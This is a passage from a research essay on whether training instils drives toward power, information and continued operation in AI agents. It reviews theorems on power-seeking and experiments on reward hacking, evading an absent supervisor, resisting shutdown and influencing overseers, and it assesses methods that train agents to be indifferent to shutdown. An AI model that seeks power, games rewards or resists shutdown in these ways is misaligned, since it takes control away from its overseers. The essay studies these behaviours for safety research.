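It also leaves out exploration. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that the agent tries, so an agent that always takes the means never discovers that skipping it is sometimes better. If the agent skips the means by chance in one episode in a thousand, and the means is useless in one episode in ten, then skipping helps in only one episode in 10,000. Noise makes the benefit harder to detect. In the first row of the table, the agent that always takes the means earns 0.9 in most episodes and −0.1 in the rest, a standard deviation of 0.3, so it takes about 900 episodes to estimate its average return to within 0.01. The benefit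 is easier to detect for an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same goal, because when the means is useless, attempts that skip it earn the full 0.1 more.

The most serious omission is generalization. An agent could learn to take the means by default and skip it only when it recognizes a goal that doesn't need it, or to skip the means by default and take it only when it recognizes a goal that does. Both rules produce the same actions on the training goals, so they earn the same reward, but they produce opposite actions on an unfamiliar goal. The expression (1 − p)c doesn't determine which rule the agent has learned.

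### Turner's argument

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, has argued that training may give AI agents an intrinsic preference for power on top of any instrumental reasons to seek it. Power here covers general-purpose means such as money, computing power and access. The argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
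2. This process will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and that behaviour will generalize.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. There is a decent chance that the circuits this reinforces will put gaining power for the AI's own sake first, and not only for the user's benefit.

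So, Turner concludes, there is a decent chance that the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

The opening premises describe what AI companies already do. The claim that many tasks involve seeking power is empirical, and it amounts to saying that p is high for some convergent means. If an agent's training tasks include no money to earn and no servers to rent, training can't reinforce acquiring either.

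The argument depends mostly on the last premise. On a task that requires a second server, one agent might rent it because the task requires it, and another because it pursues servers as an end. Both take the same action and get the same reward, so training strengthens whichever tendency led to the rental. The agents behave differently only on tasks where the second server is useless, and there training exerts a pressure of (1 − p)c. Turner's conclusion is therefore most plausible for a means that nearly every task requires and that takes very little to acquire.

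The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that this adds nothing to ordinary instrumental drives. Turner had predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations without a larger plan. In gwern's view, both predictions are already true of language models, and we should expect them to be true of any flexible agent that has to handle many kinds of tasks. For such an agent, savings and spare computing power are like insurance, usually wasted but occasionally useful. Gwern also argued that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act, and that such actions can still serve a purpose, as a muscle's movement does when the muscle responds to a signal.

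The simple model can also account for taking a means as insurance. If an agent has checked and still sees a probability q that the means will help, it should take it whenever the expected benefit, qb, exceeds the cost, c. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, that is whenever q exceeds 10%, so an agent that rents a spare server at q = 0.15 acts correctly even though it will waste the money 85% of the time. Someone who only counted idle servers would mistake this insurance for a residual drive.

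Still, an experimenter can tell the agent that the server won't help with any of its tasks, as with the spare keys. That makes q zero, so a prudent agent stops renting. An agent that values the server as an end would keep renting, and so would one that rents from a habit that no longer responds to information, but the difference between these two hardly matters for predicting behaviour. So gwern is right that Turner's two predictions don't separate the hypotheses, but a test that gives the agent better information could.

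Redwood Research describes how a drive might lose its connection to the purpose it once served. Imagine an AI that seeks high reward only because doing well in training serves some long-term goal. It needs extra computation to stop seeking reward if reward no longer serves that goal. If this computation never changes what the AI does during training, it might atrophy or never form, leaving an AI that just seeks reward. An AI could come to seek money or computing power for its own sake in the same way. The argument is speculative, but it leads to the same prediction as the table above, that drives should form toward means that were useful in practically every training task.

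However, an AI can seek power without valuing it as an end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an AI with undesirable goals that behaves well in training because it expects supervisors to penalize anything else. This behavior earns high reward, so training reinforces those goals. Such an AI values power only as a means, so experiments with surplus keys provide little evidence about it.

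### What theorems about convergence predict

Researchers have also tried to prove that most goals make power useful. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, shows that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by not being switched off. The proof relies on swapping rewards between states. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, the off state has a relatively high reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of a state the agent can reach only by staying on makes staying on the best choice. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, so at most one in n + 1 of these goals can favour shutdown. With nine such states, that is at most 10%.

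*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that are far from optimal. The extension depends on the agent being "retargetable", meaning that swaps of this kind change what it chooses.

Training doesn't assign goals at random, though. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) asked whether the result still holds for trained agents. They defined the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For an agent trained on CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

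Krakovna and Kramár then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down, and assume that none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these states, so swapping them produces another goal compatible with training. They swap the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. The agent would collect the off state's reward only once, so if the discount factor is close enough to 1, repeated visits to the other state are worth more than shutting down. Most training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, and the majority grows with the number of states it can keep revisiting.

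The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and that rewards are never negative. Turner himself objected to the second assumption. It implies that an agent's behaviour outside its training states would be close to arbitrary, but the cheese-seeking maze agents kept heading for their usual corner, which would be very unlikely if training had picked their goal at random. The colour and shape preferences that Brown and Young found in their agents are also evidence against this assumption.

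Turner also considers reward functions a poor description of what language models learn. Krakovna replied that the theorem assumes standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant to cover language models. Language-model training often penalizes straying from the pretrained model, and the theorem doesn't account for that penalty. It is also hard to see how a language-model agent could enter a situation that doesn't overlap with its training at all, since even an unfamiliar task is described in familiar words and usually involves familiar tools.

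Krakovna defends the compatible set by arguing that it can predict that an agent will avoid shutdown without predicting everything the agent does. That seems fair, but the theorem supports a high p for continued operation. It doesn't address whether an agent would preserve itself on a task where doing so is useless.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from weaker assumptions and reaches a more qualified conclusion. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random preferences among outcomes is more likely to choose it than the other. If an option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

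Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for these choices, no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option such an agent is likelier to choose. His example is easy to follow with ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each. For an agent that is happy with everything except one outcome, the first option has an expected value of 1 and the second about 0.92, so it chooses the first. For an agent that cares about only one outcome, the values are about 0.11 and 0.25, so it chooses the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which option gives more of the power that agents will want.

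Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, which is attractive for almost any goal. It may predict rather little in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

Thorstad also points out that an agent may not pursue a means even if it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the simple model, these concerns add to c. Reinforcement learning takes them into account only if they affect the reward.

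### How costly the mistake can be

In the simple model, an agent that always takes the means loses at most c in an episode. The loss can be much larger if the agent can stay at the means instead of moving on to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. On each step there, it can try to reach the means, and it succeeds with a small probability ε. The reward at the means is −1. From the means, the agent can stay or move to the end, where the reward is a large number M. After reaching the end, it returns to the common state.

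The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average reward per step of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With illustrative values of ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this is 0.97. Suppose the reward function used in training mistakenly gives some reward for being at the means. The agent can collect this reward on every step by staying there, whereas going for the end sends it back to a long wait in the common state. With the same values, staying forever is the best policy under the mistaken reward function once the reward for the means exceeds 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for the end. The agent's true average reward is then −1, the worst possible.

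Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example, using reward functions that mix each state's true reward with its long-run value, which includes the rewards it leads to later. Any share of long-run value, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a share of about 2% is sufficient.

This kind of blending is a risk when developers learn a reward function from human choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that if people want an agent to shut down and the learned reward function rewards steps toward shutdown, the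 agent might stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

In all these cases the reward is wrong, and the agent does what it favours. The maze agents developed their drive even though their reward was correct. Such a drive may well be weaker, since further training doesn't keep reinforcing it. The two problems can also combine. If a grader gives a bonus d for the means itself, the gain from checking becomes (1 − p)(c − d). Once d exceeds c, the gain is negative, and training favours taking the means even when it is useless. A judge that gives extra credit for looking thorough could, in this way, train an agent to gather information it doesn't need.

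### What language-model agents train on

For a language-model agent, p and c depend on the tasks that developers choose, and some developers publish a breakdown. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives one for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives one for a model from the electronics company Xiaomi:

| Type of agent task | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
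|---|---|---|
| Coding | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| Calculating with a code interpreter | 5,908 | not listed separately |
| General use of tools | 4,417 | 50,000 |

Search and code account for 95% of DeepSeek's agent tasks and 84% of Xiaomi's. The general tasks are fewer but more varied. DeepSeek synthesized 1,827 environments for them, each with its own tools.

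The number of environments keeps growing. *GLM-5* (2026), about a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages, along with terminal and slide-making tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks, and *Agent-World* (2026) sorts its environments into 20 broad categories with more than 2,000 subcategories. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), published in October, divides its tasks into general, reasoning and coding, and draws the general ones from public software interfaces and workspace files. But a survey from June, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), finds that a significant portion of the methods for generating environments from tasks focus on coding.

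This is enormous variety compared with XLand, which has only a handful of object types, but a list of domains doesn't show how often a given means, such as earning money, is useless. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, the agent works on real GitHub issues inside a container, with tools for running shell commands, editing text and finishing, and unit tests determine the reward. The agent has little opportunity to earn money or rent servers, so training can hardly reinforce either. This weakens Turner's premise that many tasks involve seeking power, at least for tasks of this kind. If such an agent later hoards servers, the tendency must have generalized from something else it learned in training or come from pretraining.

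A drive to gather information is more likely. Search tasks, the largest category in both breakdowns, consist almost entirely of finding information, and a coding agent usually benefits from reading more files, so p is close to 1. Unit tests give a correct program the same score whether the agent read three files or three hundred, and whether or not it opened a file of passwords. Unless something else in the training penalizes unnecessary reading, c is close to zero and there is little pressure to check.

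Computation is the only convergent means for which these reports describe a penalty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses an exponential penalty on tokens to control how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Since some problems need much more thought than others, a penalty like this rewards an agent for judging how much each one needs. A fixed limit provides less of this incentive because it discourages extra steps only when an agent is about to run out. Agent World Model has a limit of this kind, a step budget that 13.7% of its tasks exceeded.

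The published breakdowns classify tasks by domain and by whether people or programs wrote them. They have no category for tasks where extra permissions or data are useless or lower the score. Such tasks may exist among the thousands of general ones, or in separate safety training.

How developers combine the tasks also matters. Xiaomi trains separate teacher models by reinforcement learning in separate domains, then trains one student model to match each teacher in its own domain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that broad file access helps only with coding tasks, and with 95% of those, and that taking it carries a penalty of 0.01. Across Xiaomi's whole mixture of agent tasks, p would be about 0.36 and the gain from checking about 0.006. For a teacher trained only on coding tasks, p would be 0.95 and the gain 0.0005, about a thirteenth as much. The student may learn to leave files alone during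 web searches but still take all the access it can get whenever it writes code. Counting goals over the whole training process would therefore overstate how much their variety weakened the drive.

All of these figures come from research papers and from companies that release their models' weights. Comparable figures for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are hard to find. Even the more open reports give the number of tasks in each category but not how often training used each one, how often the agent could have taken more access than it needed, or how doing so affected its reward. Estimating (1 − p)c for a frontier agent would require the missing numbers, which a developer could extract from its own training logs.

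## Language models tested in the same small environments

Researchers can write a maze as text, with one character per cell, and let a language model choose the moves. This puts a pretrained agent in much the same environment as one trained from random weights. The transport formula requires this comparison, which the keys-and-chests experiments couldn't provide. Three groups published experiments of roughly this kind in 2026. None used the keys-and-chests game, and each kept some features of the earlier experiments while changing others.

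### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a whole gridworld as rows of symbols, with A for its position, G for the goal, # for a wall, D for a locked door and K for a key. At each step it moved up, down, left or right. The prompt gave the instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, the rules for keys and doors, and whether the model was already carrying a key.

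In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal, so it can use a key to reach a goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In another set of mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

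Both results fit the definition of a residual drive, though a weak one. In the two-route mazes, taking the key adds no steps, so the result only shows how the model chooses between equally good routes. The mazes without a door are a better test, because a detour to the key takes extra steps and the prompt asked for as few as possible. The model did not take the key in 83% of those runs.

Arghal and colleagues also found that 75% of the model's non-optimal moves in the doorless mazes went towards the key. Because 97.2% of all its moves were optimal, the non-optimal moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total, and chance could account for many of them. Unless the agent bumps into a wall, each move takes it one step closer to the key or one step further away, so an agent that erred at random would head towards the key roughly half the time. If the key lay in the opposite direction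 from the goal, nearly every error would count as a move towards it. The paper does not compare the 75% figure with how often the model strayed towards the same cell when it was empty.

In the two-route mazes, the model took the route with the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, which is too far above 50% to be luck. But 50% is the right baseline only if the model has no other reason to prefer that route. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same mazes without the key, but they report only how often the model succeeded, not how often it took the route where the key had been. If it took that route a hypothetical 60% of the time without the key, the key would account for only about 7 percentage points.

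Some of their other results count against a general preference for one direction. Across 300 pairs of ordinary mazes, performance didn't change significantly when the maze was reflected, rotated or transposed, or when the start and goal were swapped. However, those tests measured how well the model did, so they wouldn't reveal a habit of choosing one of two equally good routes.

The paper treats the key as harmful in the two-route mazes because the success rate was 71.4% with it and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs in each condition, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key.

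### Where the pull could come from

Nobody trained GPT-OSS-20B in these mazes, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning there made the model seek keys for their own sake. Its tendency to seek them must come from pretraining, OpenAI's further training, or the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler possibility is the prompt, which included an explanation of keys and doors even in mazes without a door, with emphasis on having to pick up the key before opening a door. The model might fetch the key because the instructions seem to call for it.

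The experiment shows that a language model can pursue a useless means before it has been rewarded for doing so in that environment. If an agent hoards something after reinforcement learning, an experimenter therefore has to compare it with the same model before that training. Otherwise, a habit the model already had will look like a drive that training created.

The model may have fetched the key by mistake, for instance because it thought there was a door somewhere. Arghal and colleagues built a tool that could help to check this, though they used it only on mazes without keys. They trained a small network, called a probe, to read from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations what the model takes each cell to contain. The probe identified around 70% of cells correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe decoded, which suggests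 that many of the model's errors come from an inaccurate picture of the maze and not from pursuing a different goal.

That figure probably overstates the point, since an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good by chance. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe finds. When the researchers replaced the activations in a single layer with those from a different maze, the model's chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it. Still, a probe that could recognize doors and keys would let researchers check directly which of them the model represented in the maze on the runs where it picked up a useless key.

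### Two scores for the same behaviour

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, made a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Several tasks have both an *observed reward*, which the agent trains on, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but the observed reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut over a penalty tile lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden reward.

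They first tested four language models without any training on the tasks. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over five random seeds. The average scores on these two tasks were:

| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
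| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini tended to step back and forth over a single arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track as intended. Çağatan and Zhao describe the failures as specification gaming, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. But apart from one test that stated the goal, their prompts gave the models only the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves, so a model would have had to learn what earns reward before it could exploit it.

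In Absent Supervisor, for example, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would take the shortcut only when unsupervised. These models behaved as one would expect of agents that didn't know about the penalty, and their two scores differ because only the hidden reward always includes the penalty.

Another task, Safe Interruptibility, concerns continued operation, a convergent means. A tile on the agent's route may shut it down, and the agent shouldn't avoid or disable the tile. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recount that when the designers of the 2017 version trained agents from scratch in this world, the A2C algorithm produced agents that resisted shutdown and Rainbow produced agents that allowed it.

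Of the four language models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest hidden reward here, at 41.3, but its written reasoning showed that it had allowed shutdown because it misunderstood the task. It mistook the letter I, which marked the shutdown tile, for an item it could collect, and walked onto it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. GPT-OSS-20B's detours for useless keys were similar, in that both models went towards something that looked collectible.

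### What reinforcement learning changed

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that makes several attempts from the same starting point, four in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Only the observed reward counted. The scores of the two larger models before and after training were as follows, with the later ones approximate:

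| Task and model size | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | 25 (two of three runs) | −56 | 10 (two of three runs) |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | 40 | −63 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | 22 | −23 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | 22 | −29 | 0 |

The third 7-billion-parameter run on Absent Supervisor stalled, and the team stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs on both tasks before they converged. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile.

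Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training raises the observed reward but fails to improve the hidden reward and can even make it worse. However, their scores for the larger models before training don't support this. Both rewards started near the minimum for these models, and the hidden reward then rose by more than 20 points in every row of the table. The observed reward rose further, so training did widen the gap between the two. The paper also describes the gap in Absent Supervisor as narrower at 14 billion parameters, but in these rounded figures it is about 15 points at both sizes.

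According to the paper, language models explore too little because they start out too competent. A network with random weights moves haphazardly and tries many things. A language model can read the grid, so it heads for the nearest reward from the beginning, and soon every attempt in a group uses the same shortcut. GRPO trains the model by comparing the attempts in a group, so it can't reinforce completing a lap if none of them does.

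They tried several remedies:

- A finer method of credit assignment, the rule by which a reward strengthens or weakens the actions before it, compared individual moves made from the same position. It changed nothing in the two tasks where they tried it.
- A prompt that encouraged the model to explore delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help.
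- A small bonus for randomness in the model's output left the shortcuts in place, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

These remedies may have failed for the simpler reason that the observed reward gives an agent little or no incentive to abandon the shortcut. In Absent Supervisor, an unsupervised agent that takes the shortcut arrives sooner and incurs no penalty, so even an agent that had thoroughly tried the safe route would return to the shortcut. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, while the trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth. A model that discovered laps would therefore gain only about two points by switching. Exploration helps an agent find policies that score better, but it can't make the agent prefer one that scores the same or worse.

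Another training task, Island Navigation, does show a model settling on a policy that scores lower than it could. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Either one ends the episode, and the agent loses a point for every step. The smaller models mistook the water tiles for the goal. Drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering until time ran out, so GRPO reinforced heading for the water. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs overcame this and scored close to the maximum, but the others did not reliably do so. Inspecting the runs showed that the agents had misread the map, though someone who watched only their moves might conclude that they had come to value water.

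The study is evidence about *proxy rewards*, which stand in for what the designers want, and it bears only indirectly on drives. The agent was rewarded each time it crossed an arrow tile in the right direction, so going back to the tile increased the reward it was trained on. In the keys-and-chests maze, by contrast, keys never gave any reward. Boat Race is closer to the case that Marklund and colleagues analysed, in which an agent mistakenly rewarded for a means to a goal keeps pursuing the means. Testing whether the trained models had acquired a drive would require removing the reward for arrow tiles, or setting a different task on the same track, and seeing whether the models still went back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao didn't run such a test.

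The researchers also didn't train any model on Safe Interruptibility, so it remains unknown whether reinforcement learning would teach a language model to resist shutdown in that environment, as it taught A2C agents to. They kept the layouts and scoring rules of the original gridworlds but shortened the episodes, and they didn't train any agents from scratch for comparison. Their study does show that reinforcement learning can still find shortcuts in a badly specified reward when it starts from a pretrained model.

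An earlier paper, *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023), tested reinforcement-learning agents and language models in the same text games. It introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with more than half a million scenes, which a language model labelled for power-seeking, harm to others and ethical violations. The team compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which played from prompts alone, with agents trained to earn the stories' points, and observed some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. The two groups differed in both model and training, so either could explain a difference in behaviour. Power is also often a good way to earn points in these stories, so an agent that seeks it may simply be playing well. The benchmark doesn't isolate cases where power is useless.

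### A reward for indifference to episode length

The experiments with the most closely matched training try to remove a preference for a means to other goals, rather than look for one. Thornley and colleagues want agents that don't care how long they keep running, since an agent that prefers longer runs has a reason to resist shutdown. Their agents should do as well as possible in a run of any length but choose between lengths at random.

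They train for this in gridworlds that contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row and can't tell the rounds apart. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The factor in front reduces a length's value each time the agent chooses it.

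Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.8, and the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first four rounds. Choosing it again in the fifth multiplies the reward by 0.64, while choosing the short run multiplies it by about 1.56. An agent that remembered earlier rounds could alternate between the lengths, but one that can't tell the rounds apart does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this reward over several rounds behaves in the way they want.

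They measure the behaviour with two scores. *Usefulness* is the average share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ_l P(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l)

*Neutrality* measures how random the choice of length is, and with two lengths it runs from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same one, to 1, for an even split:

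Neutrality = −Σ_l P(l) log₂ P(l)

Thornley and colleagues tested the reward on very simple agents that stored their policy in a table. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tried it on neural networks that they trained for 100 million steps with either PPO or A2C, and on the language model Llama-3.2-3B. On gridworlds and prompts that the agents hadn't seen in training, the scores were:

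| Agent | Reward used in training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent, PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| Gridworld agent, PPO | Length-indifferent | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | Length-indifferent | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Length-indifferent | 1.000 | 0.966 |

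An agent that chose between two lengths and took one of them 79% of the time in every gridworld would have a neutrality of about 0.74. So the gridworld agents still noticeably favoured one length, at least in some gridworlds. Their higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that randomness in training kept the agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

The language model and the gridworld agents had the same reward formula, but the language model had an easier task, so its near-perfect scores don't mean that it learned the behaviour better. It never moved through a gridworld. Instead, each prompt described a situation and offered five options, such as pressing the button and taking the more valuable coin, or leaving the button alone and taking the less valuable one. To be useful, the model only had to identify the more valuable coin on offer, while the gridworld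 agents had to find their way to the coins through layouts they had never seen.

With the ordinary reward, Llama pressed the button in all 1,000 test prompts. Pressing the button led to the more valuable coin, so this behavior isn't a residual drive. After training with the new reward, Llama chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times.

### What indifference costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that these agents give up coins they could have collected, and that the usefulness score does not reflect the loss. In a hypothetical gridworld where a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses between them at random and then collects every available coin would have a usefulness of 1.000, the maximum, but would average 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would take the long run every time and get 100. The loss grows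 without limit as coins are added to the long run. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off not having paid his taxes.

Cullen and colleagues concede that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They reply that agents outside the laboratory rarely choose exactly how long they will run, though their actions change the odds of running for different lengths of time. A suitably trained agent should treat those odds as fixed and do its work well however long it runs. In theory, such an agent loses little on ordinary tasks, but in the first version of their study, they left testing this to future experiments.

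They ran a first test of whether the training discourages resistance to shutdown. Each of 100 prompts gave the model two options. It could influence a human overseer, which reduced oversight and raised its expected reward, or leave the overseer alone, which earned more for any given length of run. The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the one trained with the new reward did so 47% of the time. The drop is large, but a model that had only learned to choose at random between the two options would also influence the overseer about half the time.

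A revised version of the study helps to separate these explanations. The team trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts covering 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option for both a short and a long run. The researchers then wrote 500 test prompts in which the model could pay to make an early shutdown less likely. An invented example shows how such a choice works:

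| Option | Short run | Long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 50% chance, 10 points | 50% chance, 30 points | 20 |
| Influence shutdown | 10% chance, 9 points | 90% chance, 27 points | 25.2 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score will influence shutdown, while one that treats the odds as fixed won't, because influencing shutdown earns less in both kinds of run. The average probability Qwen gave to influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. If training had simply made the models choose at random, both averages would have moved towards 0.5, but Qwen's fell well below that and Llama's moved further from it.

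The protection this offers depends on how developers run the model. Influencing shutdown was the most probable option on 59% of prompts for the original Qwen and on fewer than 1% after training, so the trained model would almost never influence shutdown if it always took its most probable option. But developers often sample answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and the trained Qwen would then still influence shutdown in about three out of ten cases.

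The control prompts suggest that the two models learned somewhat different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score at every run length, and was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so carried no penalty or improved its score at every run length. This looks more like a learned aversion to the option than indifference to how long it runs.

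One reward formula, first tried on agents that stored their policy in a table, had much the same effect on pretrained language models, which is encouraging for transfer. But in every prompt the model made a single choice from a written list, with the payoffs and the odds of shutdown stated. The environments the team wants to try next include OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, where an agent has to operate a computer over many steps.

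## Pretrained knowledge and habits

Unlike a maze agent, a language model has already learned what keys, money, servers and off switches are for before reinforcement learning begins. It also starts with habits, which make up its *pretraining prior*, the probabilities it assigns to its possible actions when reinforcement learning begins.

Pretrained knowledge should weaken a drive that rests on a mistake, but it can also help a drive form. A maze agent has to discover by chance that something is useful before it can pursue it. A language model already knows that an administrator's password gives access to more files and that money can be used to rent servers, so it may try to get both in its first episodes, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen those attempts.

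Habits can also work in either direction. Models learn from text about people who return borrowed tools and ask before spending money, but also from game walkthroughs in which the player picks up everything, and from stories about computers that fight being switched off. GPT-OSS-20B's detours for a useless key may be a habit learned from such walkthroughs.

### How much of a habit survives

Language-model training often penalizes a model for straying from its starting point. With that penalty, training maximizes

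E_π[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ the starting one and r(a) the reward for action a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The policy that does best on this objective is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

so each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

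Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can take a useless object at a cost of 0.1 or leave it alone at no cost. Training then divides the odds of taking it by exp(0.1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. The probability of taking the object after training is:

| Starting probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
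| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.0004 |

All three agents in the middle column had the same reward and trained to the optimum. Training lowered the rate at which the third agent took a useless object from 90% to 77%. Someone who saw only the trained agent might conclude that reinforcement learning had created a strong drive. With the same β, getting this habit below 5% would take a penalty of about 0.51, compared with 0.29 for the habit that started at 50%.

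Many recent recipes for training reasoning models make β very small or drop the penalty altogether. The right-hand column shows that the starting probability then has almost no effect on the optimum, and a habit that lowers reward should disappear. If a habit doesn't affect reward, the best policy under the penalty keeps it at its starting probability, but without the penalty every probability scores equally well, so the habit may persist or drift. Reading more files than a coding task needs is probably close to this case, because unit tests don't penalize it.

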